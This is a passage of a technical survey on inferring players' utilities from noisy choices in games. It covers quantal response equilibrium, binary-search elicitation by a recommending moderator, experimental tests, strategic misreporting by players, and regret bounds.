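### The price of watching

If the error shrinks like 1/√N, the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the target error, as it does for sampled logit choices under chosen queries. The earlier lower bound needs a small adjustment here because changing the utilities also changes the equilibrium, and therefore the players' beliefs. But the equilibrium in these zero-sum games changes smoothly with the utilities, so the evidence each round provides for distinguishing two payoff tables still shrinks with the square of the difference between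 them.

For logit players, choosing the queries does not improve the rate, but it ensures that there are enough equations and can greatly reduce the constant, as the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.09 in the zero-sum example illustrate. By contrast, an improvement-only player's choices at one fixed belief reveal at most how she ranks her actions there, and an observer who cannot change that belief will never locate a tie, no matter how many rounds they observe.

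## When people do not choose by the assumed rule

The binary search of Alanqary and colleagues assumes that the player never takes an action worse than the recommended one. If she does take a worse action even once, the moderator keeps the wrong half of the interval and never returns to the other half.

### One slip in the binary search

In the three-action example, *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4). To find the proportions of w(*b*, *c*) = (−3, 2), the moderator recommends *b* and varies τ, the ratio of L's probability to R's. Action *c* should leave the set at τ = 2/3. Suppose the player switches to *c* once at the fourth step, where τ is 0.75 and switching lowers her expected utility by only 1/7.

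| Step | Without a slip: τ, answer, interval left | With a slip at step 4: τ, answer, interval left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75, no, 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75, yes, 0.75 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.625, yes, 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.875, no, 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.688, no, 0.625 to 0.688 | 0.813, no, 0.75 to 0.813 |
| 7 | 0.656, yes, 0.656 to 0.688 | 0.781, no, 0.75 to 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.672, no, 0.656 to 0.672 | 0.766, no, 0.75 to 0.766 |
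| 9 | 0.664, yes, 0.664 to 0.672 | 0.758, no, 0.75 to 0.758 |

She answers every question after the slip correctly, but the search still converges to 0.75, the value at which she slipped. The estimated proportions therefore approach −4/3 to 1 instead of −3/2 to 1. The error grows when the moderator puts the vectors on a common scale. Even if the other two searches are exact, a moderator that sets w(*a*, *b*) to its true value of (−1, 2) will conclude that w(*b*, *c*) is (−4, 3).

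Even rare slips matter. Suppose the player takes *c* once in a hundred choices when it is worse than *b*, and the moderator waits for seven choices before answering no. Five of the nine correct answers are no, so the chance of at least one false yes is about 30 per cent. With sixteen steps it is 47 per cent. Longer waits raise the chance further. Under Lemma 3, each test takes about 102 choices when βC = 2, and the same player has a 64 per cent chance of slipping at least once in each test.

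The moderator can guard against slips by requiring *c* to appear more than once before answering yes. Near the tie between *b* and *c*, the player takes *c* about half the time if it is in the set. If she slips once in a hundred choices, observing eleven choices and requiring *c* to appear at least twice keeps the chance of either kind of wrong answer below 1 per cent. The chance that a slip spoils a nine-step search falls from 30 to under 3 per cent, and the search takes 99 choices instead of at most 63. If she slips one time in ten, 25 choices and a threshold of seven give the same protection. Repeating the original seven-choice test three times and taking the majority answer is less efficient, because it uses 21 choices and still leaves a 1.3 per cent chance of a false yes at the lower slip rate.

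A threshold works only if real improvements are more frequent than slips. Near the tie between *a* and *c*, where *b* is better than both, a player with β = 10 who hears *a* takes *c* about once in 150 choices, which is less frequent than even a 1 per cent slip rate.

Alanqary and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding recommendations that players will follow, and it has the same weakness. The moderator keeps the set of utility tables that could still be true, picks one near the centre and recommends a correlated equilibrium of that table. When players deviate, the moderator discards every table under which their deviations would have lowered their utilities in total. Total regret over T rounds is then at most of order n·M·log T. But if players deviate by mistake, the moderator may discard the true table, and the algorithm never restores it.

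All these remedies assume that slips stay rare even when the options are nearly tied. If slips become more common near a tie, as errors did in the early experiments with lights and sounds, the moderator again needs the inverse-square number of observations that ordinary logit choice requires.

### Error distributions that can fit any behaviour

An observer who doubts the logit rule might leave the error distribution unspecified. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE can then explain any behaviour in any single game.

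Take a finite game with known payoffs, and any choice probabilities that give every action of every player a positive chance. The theorem says that there are error distributions, one for each player, that make these probabilities a QRE. Each error has mean zero and is added to the expected payoff of one action. The theorem holds even under either one of these restrictions:

- a player's errors are independent across her actions, though their distributions may differ
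- a player's errors have the same distribution for every action, though they may depend on one another.

The ordinary logit rule imposes independence and identical distributions together, so it does rule out some behaviour.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate the theorem with a choice between two options worth 1 and 2. Suppose the player values the better option correctly but overrates the worse one by 2 with probability 0.9 and underrates it by 18 with probability 0.1. Her errors average zero, but she chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time. The same result can occur when the two errors have identical distributions but depend on each other, so that the error on the worse option is usually 2 above the error on the better one and occasionally 18 below it.

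Haile and colleagues also conclude that if known payoffs are consistent with any behaviour in a game, then observing behaviour in that game cannot rule out any payoffs. This is worse than the problem facing an observer of a single logit QRE, who has too few equations to determine the utilities but can still use the log-odds to rule some out.

Showing the player many beliefs does not help by itself, because her errors could have a different distribution at each belief. Haile and colleagues therefore propose an assumption called invariance, that the error distribution stays the same when payoffs change. The moderator needs the corresponding assumption that it stays the same when beliefs change. To test this when the player has two actions, the moderator can move her belief along a straight line, so that her expected gain from switching changes at a constant rate. Under invariance, the share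 of her choices that go to one action can only rise or only fall along the line, so if it rises and then falls, no fixed error distribution can explain her choices.

Invariance may well be false. Haile and colleagues note that people might make larger errors when the stakes are higher. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices did not become less variable when payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred. A logit rule with fixed β predicts that they would. A power rule, under which the odds depend on the ratio of two payoffs instead of their difference, fitted better. Since adding a constant changes these ratios, an observer who knew that players followed such a rule could learn something about the constants t.

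### Ruling out perverse errors

Goeree and colleagues replied to an earlier draft by Haile and colleagues, agreeing that the errors need restrictions but placing the restrictions on the choice probabilities themselves. In a regular QRE,

- every action has a positive probability
- the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs
- raising the expected payoff of one action, with the others fixed, makes that action more likely
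- an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

The last condition, monotonicity, excludes the player who takes the worse option 90 per cent of the time.

These conditions can be restrictive even though they specify no formula. In a version of matching pennies, Row wins 1 if the players match and loses 1 if they don't, except that she wins 9 when she plays Up and Column plays Left. Column wins 1 if they don't match and loses 1 if they do. Row does better with Up whenever Column plays Left more than a sixth of the time, and Column does better with Left whenever Row plays Up less than half the time. If Row played Up less than half the time, Column would have to play Left at least half the time, but then Up would be better for Row and she would have to play it more often than Down. So Row must play Up at least half the time, and Column must play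 Left between a sixth and half of the time. These ranges cover only one sixth of all possible combinations of probabilities.

The moderator also needs only monotonicity to find ties. If the player always chooses the better of two actions more often, counting choices reveals the sign of the expected gain at any belief. The proof of Theorem 4 uses no other assumption about behaviour, so with unlimited observations, choice frequencies identify the utilities up to positive affine equivalence in generic games without weakly dominated actions, under any monotone choice rule. This holds even if the player's β changes from one belief to the next. However, a moderator that converts log-odds directly into utility differences needs choices to follow the logit formula.

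Monotonicity holds if swapping the errors of any two actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It can fail if a player judges some actions less accurately than others. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal errors. The error on the worst option has a variance of 10, and the other two errors have variances of 0.01. The player then takes the worst option about 26 per cent of the time and the middle one almost never, because only the worst option's error is ever large enough to put it ahead of the best. (They put the shares of the worst and best options at about one half each, which would require a much larger variance.)

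### Tests on people

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) tested QRE across several games in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. They assumed invariance, risk neutrality and a single equilibrium in each game, but no particular error distribution. Their test uses a cycle of games, meaning a sequence that ends with the game it began with. At each step from one game to the next, they multiply the change in each action's expected payoff by that action's share of choices before the change, and add up the results. Under QRE, the total over the whole cycle cannot be positive. With only two actions, this means an action cannot become less frequent when its expected advantage over the other grows.

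The 96 subjects, students at the University of California, Irvine, played card-matching games with three actions per player. The four games differed only in the row player's payoffs. In Nash equilibrium, the row player takes each action a third of the time in all four games. But when the reward for matching the joker rose from 30 to 55, row players chose the joker 44 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) allows a player's own payoffs to affect their choices in this way.

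The pooled data nevertheless contradicted QRE. In the 2016 version of the paper, Melo and colleagues report a test statistic of 68.2, well above the 5 per cent critical value of 30.0, and the violations came entirely from the row role. When they tested each subject against the actual play of her opponents, they rejected quantal response for only 7 of the 96 subjects in the row role and 16 in the column role. People may respond to payoffs too differently for a common error distribution to describe them all. But each subject played only 10 or 20 rounds of each game, so the individual tests could easily have missed moderate violations.

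Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) collected far more data per person for *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. At the University of Vienna, 100 participants each played 200 matching-pennies games in which one payoff for each player varied between 10 and 48. The researchers tested whether each participant followed some fixed quantal-response rule in responding to the other side's actual choice frequencies.

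| Assumptions about the participant | Share of participants for whom the test rejects quantal response |
|---|---|
| Utility equals money, errors are logistic | 70% |
| Only one of these two assumptions | about 50% |
| Neither | 30% |

In simulations with 200 choices per player, the test rejected quantal response somewhat too often when players were in fact following it, so the 30 per cent rejection rate may be an overestimate. Most participants' choices were therefore compatible with some form of quantal response, but the standard form failed for most of them.

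A rejected model can still predict well. Across all 10,000 choices by each side, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected every version of QRE, including the most flexible. Yet the versions with a flexible error distribution achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible improvement in fit over random choice. They also best predicted the choices of participants left out of the estimation.

The estimated errors were more often small or very large, and less often moderate, than a logistic distribution with the same variance would imply. If very large errors are common, a player takes a very bad action more often than the logit rule predicts, so an observer who infers utilities from log-odds concludes that the action is less bad than it is. The observer therefore underestimates large utility differences relative to moderate ones.

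### A rationality parameter that does not stay fixed

The good fit of logit QRE in many published experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers typically estimate a new β for each treatment. Haile and colleagues survey the exceptions. A single fixed error distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players each name a sum of money and the lower claim earns a bonus. But a formal test on auction data rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution performed poorly across the games they analysed. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. Wu and colleagues took estimates of β from earlier experiments that ranged from 4 to 16, which suggests how large the differences can be.

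Players also differ. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer built such differences into the logit model in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. If an observer ignores these differences and pools the players' choices, the pooled frequencies will not follow the logit formula even if every individual does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Suppose half the players have β = 1 and half have β = 4. On average they defect 94.0 per cent of the time against cooperators and 85.7 per cent against defectors. The log-odds of these averages are 2.76 and 1.79, so the observer would infer that the first gain is 1.5 times the second instead of twice.

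This problem does not affect ties, because two equally good actions are chosen equally often for every β. A mixture of players with the same utilities but different values of β therefore has the same ties as each player alone. But the prisoner's dilemma has no ties, and its gains can be recovered only through the exact shape of the choice rule.

### Noise that favours one action

Ties lead to wrong answers when errors push choices towards one action. Suppose a player chooses between *b* and *c*, with w(*b*, *c*) = (−3, 2). She judges *b* correctly but overrates *c* by 1 three-quarters of the time and underrates it by 3 otherwise, so her errors average zero. Her true expected gain from *c* is 2 − 5p, where p is her belief in L. She chooses *c* exactly when she overrates it and p is below 3/5. She therefore chooses *c* 75 per cent of the time when p is below 3/5 and never when it is above.

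An observer who places the tie where *c* stops being the more frequent action will put it at p = 3/5 instead of 2/5, and will infer utility differences in the proportion −2 to 3 instead of −3 to 2. This adds the player's usual error of +1 to both entries of the utility-difference vector. More observations cannot correct the mistake, because the player's choices would look exactly the same if she liked *c* better by 1 and her errors were lower by the same amount.

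Hoelzemann and colleagues found such a bias. Their participants overrated whichever action appeared at the top of the screen by about 3 euros, or 6 per cent of the highest possible reward. They would therefore choose an action at the bottom less than half the time even if it were better by 2 euros, which contradicts monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no systematic evidence for such behaviour. In the three-action example, 6 per cent of the highest utility is 0.24. If *c* were at the top, it would tie with *b* at about p = 0.45 instead of p = 0.40.

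The researchers could measure this bias because they had set the payoffs in euros. The moderator does not know the payoffs, but it can cancel the bias by showing each action at the top equally often. If the errors are otherwise symmetric, players will then choose each action half the time overall at the true tie.

The recommendation itself may cause a similar bias. Suppose an otherwise improvement-only player leaves the recommended action only if she gains at least 0.25. When the moderator recommends *b*, she stops switching to *c* at p = 0.35. When it recommends *c*, she starts switching to *b* at p = 0.45. The true tie is halfway between, at p = 0.40. The algorithm of Alanqary and colleagues searches each pair of actions in only one direction, so it would report one of the two wrong values. Searching in both directions would reveal the bias, and averaging the two results would remove it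 if it is equally strong for both actions, but this would double the number of binary searches.

### Assuming less about the errors

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) studies how to learn a person's utility from many noisy choices between pairs of options. The person's errors can take almost any form, as long as the person chooses the preferred option more often than the other by at least some fixed margin. The errors may differ from pair to pair, which standard models with additive noise usually don't allow.

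The margin greatly reduces the number of choices needed to compare two actions with similar utilities. If a player takes the better action at least 60 per cent of the time, however close the utilities are, about 130 choices show which one is better with a 1 per cent chance of error. The binary search would then still need only a nearly logarithmic number of observations. But the logit rule doesn't satisfy this condition, and the experiments with lights and sounds are evidence against it too.

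Chambers and colleagues also show that learning a person's preferences is not always enough to learn her utilities. Suppose we divide all of a player's utilities by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on. Each version predicts the same choices, but the sequence approaches a game in which every utility is zero. Fixing the scale in advance, as the moderator does, avoids this problem. Chambers and colleagues prove that learning preferences is enough in a broad class of models where people choose among monetary payoffs that depend on an uncertain state. Their proof assumes that a person prefers an option that pays more in every state. The moderator cannot make a similar assumption, because it does not know which outcomes a player prefers.

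Response times can help show which option a person prefers when the one she chooses more often may be the worse one. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, assume that a person decides faster the better one option seems than the other at that moment. Suppose that, by every point in time, at least as many trials have ended in a choice of x as in a choice of y. Then a momentary advantage of any given size or more is at least as common for x as for y. The average advantage of x over y therefore cannot be negative, whatever the distribution of the noise.

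For example, the player who takes the worse option 90 per cent of the time decides slowly when she takes it, because it then seems better by only 1. She decides quickly when she takes the better option, because it then seems better by 19. Early on, all the finished trials have ended in the better option, but by the end most have ended in the worse one. Neither option meets the condition at all times, so an observer who used the condition would draw no conclusion, whereas one who only counted choices would get the ranking wrong. A platform that recommends routes or prices could record response times, but it would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading the recommendation and working out what the others will do.

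## What is assumed about beliefs, honesty and the moderator's power

In each step of the binary search, the moderator always recommends the same action, *b*, to one player and sometimes recommends L and sometimes R to her opponent. The search works only if she expects him to comply. But he knows the mechanism, so he knows that she always hears *b*, and he learns nothing more about her from his own recommendation. His better reply to *b* is therefore the same whether he hears L or R. Unless he is indifferent between them, one of the two recommendations is bad advice, and under the improvement-only rule he ignores bad advice at least half the time.

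Alanqary and colleagues assume that she still expects him to comply, because in their model she forms her belief only from the mechanism and her own recommendation. This would be reasonable in a correlated equilibrium, but the search queries are generally not correlated equilibria, so a player who considers the game from her opponent's position has good reason to doubt that he will comply.

### When the player expects some disobedience

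In the three-action example, where *a* = (4, 0), *b* = (3, 2) and *c* = (0, 4), suppose the player expects her opponent to play L a quarter of the time when he hears R. If the mechanism implies a belief in L of p = 0.6, she actually expects L with probability 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7.

At p = 0.6, *b* is worth 2.6 and *a* is worth 2.4, so a player who heard *a* would sometimes switch to *b*. At p = 0.7, *a* is worth 2.8 and *b* is worth 2.7, so she never switches. The moderator concludes that *a* is better than *b* at p = 0.6, although they don't tie until p = 2/3. The same error occurs in every search.

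| Actions | True tie | Tie the moderator finds | True proportions | Estimated proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 2/3 | 5/9 | −1 : 2 | −4 : 5 |
| *b* and *c* | 2/5 | 1/5 | −3 : 2 | −4 : 1 |
| *a* and *c* | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1 : 1 | −2 : 1 |

The moderator thinks that switching from *a* to *b* gains 1.25 times as much against R as it loses against L, when the gain is really twice the loss. It cannot detect the error by checking that the vectors add up, because (−1, 1.25) + (−3, 0.75) does equal (−4, 2). It has correctly worked out what each action is worth to her when her opponent *hears* L or R, but mistakes this for what each action is worth when he *plays* L or R. Its predictions stay right as long as she expects him to disobey at the same rate, but that rate depends on what he would gain by disobeying, which changes from one mechanism to another.

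If she expects him to ignore R half the time, her belief in L never falls below 1/2. Action *c* is then never better than *b*, and the moderator concludes that *b* dominates *c*.

The moderator can sometimes avoid this problem by hiding the query inside a mechanism that both players have reason to follow. Suppose the opponent earns 1 for playing L against *a* or R against *c*, and nothing for the reverse, and that his choice matters less when she plays *b*. In 95 per cent of rounds, the moderator recommends either *a* and L or *c* and R, equally often. In the other 5 per cent, the moderator recommends *b* to her and either L or R to him, in the proportion being tested. He follows both recommendations because she is almost certainly playing *a* when he hears L and *c* when he hears R. But the search takes twenty times as many rounds, and the moderator must know enough about both players' utilities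 to design the mechanism. If R is never his best response, no mechanism can give him a reason to play it.

### What people do with recommendations

Laboratory evidence suggests that beliefs about other people's compliance matter a great deal. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* reports an experiment with the hawk-dove game, in which each player wants to be aggressive if the other yields, but both do badly if neither yields. Subjects received recommendations from a correlated equilibrium but were reluctant to follow some of them. They did follow them when playing against robots that always complied, even when another person received the robot's earnings. The paper concludes that subjects had been reluctant because they were unsure what the others expected, not because they were concerned about the other person's earnings.

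*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) used a similar game and a procedure close to the moderator's, in which subjects received private recommendations drawn from publicly announced distributions. According to the working-paper version, subjects followed the recommendations only if they came from a correlated equilibrium that gave higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. Binary-search queries would usually not meet this condition.

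A platform could also tell players how many others comply. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), participants saw forecast travel times and a rating of the recommendations based on earlier participants' experience. The forecasts assumed that the share of drivers who comply was proportional to the rating and the rest chose as earlier participants had. In the long run, participants' choices closely matched their recommendations. However, drivers had good reason to follow these recommendations, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to search queries.

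Players also have to know the mechanism exactly. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, studied followers who must infer a leader's mixed strategy from her past actions. After k interactions, the leader's loss from their uncertainty is at most of order 1/√k, and in some games it shrinks no faster. A player who had to estimate p = 0.6 from experience would need about 2,400 observations for a standard error of 0.01, and would have to start again whenever the moderator changed the mechanism.

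### Players who think ahead

Alanqary and colleagues also assume that each player considers only the current round when responding. A player who expects the moderator to use her answers later may do better by answering falsely.

In the commitment game from Letchford and colleagues, the follower can gain by acting as if he had different utilities. He earns 1 for playing L against U or R against D, so if he is honest he switches from L to R when the probability of D reaches 0.5. The leader's best commitment then gives her 3.5 and him 0.5. If he instead acts as if he switched only at 0.9, the leader commits to D with probability 0.9. He then earns 0.9, and she earns 3.1, which is still better than the 2 she would get by letting him play L.

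Lying lowers his payoff during the search, because he has to play L at some commitments where R is better. In a ten-step binary search he earns about 4.8 in total instead of 5.5. But he then gains 0.4 in every later round, which makes up the loss within two rounds.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, showed that a follower can always compute false payoffs that deceive the leader optimally or nearly optimally, in various kinds of learning interaction. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader who learns by trial and error which of her actions gives the highest reward. If the follower knows her rewards, he can fix a false pattern of responses in advance, and she will learn the best action against that pattern. He need not know her rewards at the start. *Learning to Manipulate a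 Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes a patient follower who first explores the leader's payoffs and then exploits them. It also cites a result that designing the leader's best defence, even approximately, is NP-hard.

The moderator has no payoffs in the game, but its recommendations affect the players, so they have similar reasons to lie. Suppose two drivers both want the fast road, but each does worse there than on the slow road if the other takes it too. A driver who takes the fast road whatever the moderator recommends will seem to always prefer it. The only correlated equilibrium of the game the moderator infers then has her take the fast road and the other driver take the slow one. She would have less influence if the moderator pooled the choices of many similar drivers.

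### What honesty costs

In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, Echenique and Prasad (2019) asked how many extra questions an experimenter needs if the person answering may lie. They studied one person who answers for payment, outside any game.

Their examples show that binary search gives people a reason to lie. Suppose an experimenter uses it to find which sure amount, from 1 to 7 dollars, a person values as much as a lottery. The true amount is 3 dollars, and she pays him according to one of his answers, chosen at random. If he is honest, she offers him 4, 2 and 3 dollars in turn, and he takes the 4, the lottery and the 3, which are worth 3.33 dollars to him on average. If he pretends that the amount is 5 dollars, she offers 4, 6 and 5, and he takes the lottery, the 6 and the 5, which are worth 4.67 dollars on average.

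Echenique and Prasad require the experimenter to carry out the person's choice on the last question. They call an algorithm incentive compatible if, after enough questions, no strategy earns him more than τ above what he would earn by answering honestly, with probability at least 1 − ν. They measure a method by the number of questions it needs to meet this condition and to learn an honest person's preferences or beliefs to within ε, with high probability.

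The main result concerns a person's beliefs about which of n states of the world will occur.

| Method | Questions | Protection against lying |
|---|---|---|
| A separate binary search for each state | n·log(n/ε) | None |
| Questions based on a scoring rule | n^1.5·log n·max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)) | Gains above τ are unlikely |
| Trying every belief on a fine grid | (n/ε)^n | Complete |

The second method uses the spherical scoring rule, which turns each belief into a list of rewards, one per state. The reward for a state is its probability divided by the length of the belief vector. A person whose true belief is (0.6, 0.4) expects to earn 0.72 from the rewards for that belief, but only 0.64 from the rewards for (0.9, 0.1). Each question offers the rewards for two beliefs that the person's answers have not yet ruled out. By the last question, he is choosing between two lists that both suit his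 true belief if he has answered honestly, or a false belief if he has lied.

Ensuring honesty therefore doesn't change how the number of questions grows with precision, which remains logarithmic. It does multiply the number of questions by about √n·log n, where n is the number of states, as long as τ is not too small. For 100 states this factor is about 46, ignoring constants. √n is a polynomial factor, although Echenique and Prasad describe the difference as subpolynomial.

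The moderator pays nobody, so it cannot use this method. The players also have more at stake than a last question, because they earn utility in every round.

### Paying the players

The principal in the model of Zhang and colleagues has more power, because it can add a payment to a player's utility from any action and also send private signals.

With payments, the principal can learn utility differences that best responses alone don't reveal. In the earlier example, changing *c* from (0, 4) to (−3, 6) left all the player's best responses unchanged. At a belief of 0.48, *b* is best in both versions, but the second-best action is *c* in the original and *a* in the modified version. If the principal offers the player 1 for playing either *a* or *c*, she switches to the second-best action, so her choice distinguishes the two versions. Zhang and colleagues find every utility difference by binary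 search on payments, in order n·M·log(1/ε) rounds, even when some actions are weakly dominated. Their result assumes that players never choose an action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would rule out.

In their second model, Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players are no-regret learners, like the player in Yorulmaz and Başar's work. A player's regret is how much less she earned in total than she would have by always playing the best single action. If she earned 600 and could have earned 640 by always playing *b*, her regret is at least 40. Zhang and colleagues assume that regret never exceeds K·√T after T rounds, where K is a constant that may depend on the game, so any average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

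Binary search works poorly with such players because their past earnings affect what they do next. If a player has so far earned 50 more than any single action would have given her, she can play badly for many rounds and still meet the condition.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat learning as a zero-sum game between the principal and the player. The principal starts by offering 1 for every action. Whenever the player takes an action, the principal lowers the payment for it slightly and raises the others to keep the average across actions at 1. Over time, each action's average payment settles near a level that makes all actions about equally attractive. L's utilities for *a*, *b* and *c*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, are 1, 0.75 and 0. Her average payments approach 0.58, 0.83 and 1.58, so utility plus payment approaches 1.58 for each action. The principal can therefore infer the differences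 between her utilities from the differences between the average payments.

With several players, the principal studies one at a time and offers each of the others a payment of 2 for a specified action. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, the payment makes that action better than any alternative by at least 1. The others therefore rarely deviate, and the player under study need not simply trust that they will comply. The principal also sends each player a signal that identifies her current task, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a player's regret is small for each signal separately. Otherwise, earnings from one task could distort her behaviour in the next.

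This takes a number of rounds polynomial in M and proportional to 1/ε². Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of

K²/(4ε²)

rounds, in addition to the bound from counting bits. The proof uses a player who acts as if her utilities differed from the true ones by up to ε. This raises her regret by at most εT, so if ε is at most K/(2√T) she can still meet the no-regret condition, and the principal cannot tell that her utilities are different. The inverse square is therefore unavoidable, but the bounds are otherwise far apart. For two drivers with three roads each, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 2,500 rounds. The most explicit upper bound is about 1.4 billion, ignoring constants.

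The payments can also be expensive. With one player who always chooses her best action, the principal can raise each offer slowly until she accepts and keep its total spending below a limit that does not depend on ε. But to learn how the others behave when one player takes an action he dislikes, the principal may have to pay that player in every round. Zhang and colleagues prove that learning a game with n players can require total payments of at least a constant times the number of rounds needed to learn a game with n − 1 players.

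### Good recommendations without identified utilities

A moderator that only wants players to follow its advice does not need to learn all their utilities. The low-regret algorithm of Alanqary and colleagues recommends a correlated equilibrium of a guessed utility table and discards the tables that the players' deviations rule out. It needs no payments and works for both improvement-only players and best responders.

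Each table is a single vector of utility differences, scaled to have length at most 1. The moderator enlarges the remaining set by 1/T in every direction and takes the centre of gravity of the enlarged set as its guess. It keeps using the same mechanism until somebody deviates, then makes a new guess.

Suppose the moderator guesses that w(*a*, *b*), leaving out the scaling, is (−2, 1), but it is really (−1, 2). The moderator recommends *a* with probability 0.40, split equally between L and R. Under the guess, her incentive to switch to *b* is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, so the moderator expects her to comply. Her true incentive, calculated earlier, is 0.2, so she may switch. If she does and the opponent complies, the moderator discards every table in which the switch loses more against L than it gains against R.

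The moderator's regret in that round is the player's true incentive to deviate, 0.2, and its guess of this incentive was off by 0.4. Regret can never exceed the error in the guess, because the guessed incentive for the observed deviations is always zero or less. The moderator therefore has large regret only when its guess was badly wrong, and it then learns a lot.

To bound the total, Alanqary and colleagues use a lemma from earlier work on cutting-plane methods, which shrink a set of candidates by repeatedly slicing it. If the remaining tables disagree widely about the incentive in question, a cut through the centre removes a fixed share of the enlarged set's volume. If they disagree only slightly, the error is small. The enlarged set always contains a ball of radius 1/T, so the number of large cuts is at most of order N·log T, where N is the length of the list. The enlargement is necessary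 because a set can have almost no volume and still be very long in one direction. Since N is less than n·M, Theorem 8 gives a total regret of

O(n·M·log T).

For two drivers choosing among three roads, n·M is 18. Ignoring constants, the bound averages 0.017 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.00025 per round over a million rounds.

### What the regret bound measures

The moderator's regret differs from a player's regret in the model of Zhang and colleagues. It measures how much players could gain by departing from the advice in the way they actually did, not how well off they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, advising both players to defect produces zero regret, even though both would be better off cooperating. A player who follows bad advice adds nothing to the regret in that round.

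The measure also gives too little weight to rare recommendations. In the example, a best responder who hears *a* gains 0.5 by switching. She hears *a* in 40 per cent of rounds, so she gains 0.20 per round on average. Alanqary and colleagues do not divide by the probability of the recommendation, so they count only 0.20 instead of 0.5 in each round where she hears *a*, and the average regret comes to 0.08. The moderator can correct this by dividing each player's part of the cut by the probability of her recommendation. This does not change the signs of the incentives, so the same proof then applies to the players' actual gains.

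The bound covers best responders because the cut requires only that players do not make themselves worse off by deviating. This is consistent with the earlier result that best responses may leave utilities unidentified. Suppose the moderator guesses *c* = (−3, 6) when the truth is (0, 4), and is right about everything else. Both games have the same best responses and therefore the same correlated equilibria. A best responder follows every recommendation, so the regret is zero and the moderator, which learns only what it needs to predict compliance, never revises its guess.

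This algorithm depends less on the obedience assumption than the binary search does, because players have more reason to expect one another to comply as the guesses improve. False beliefs can still cause lasting errors. Suppose the moderator recommends *b* at p = 0.6, and the player again expects L with probability 0.7. She switches to *a*, although this lowers her actual expected utility by 0.2. If nobody else deviates in that round, the moderator discards the true table.
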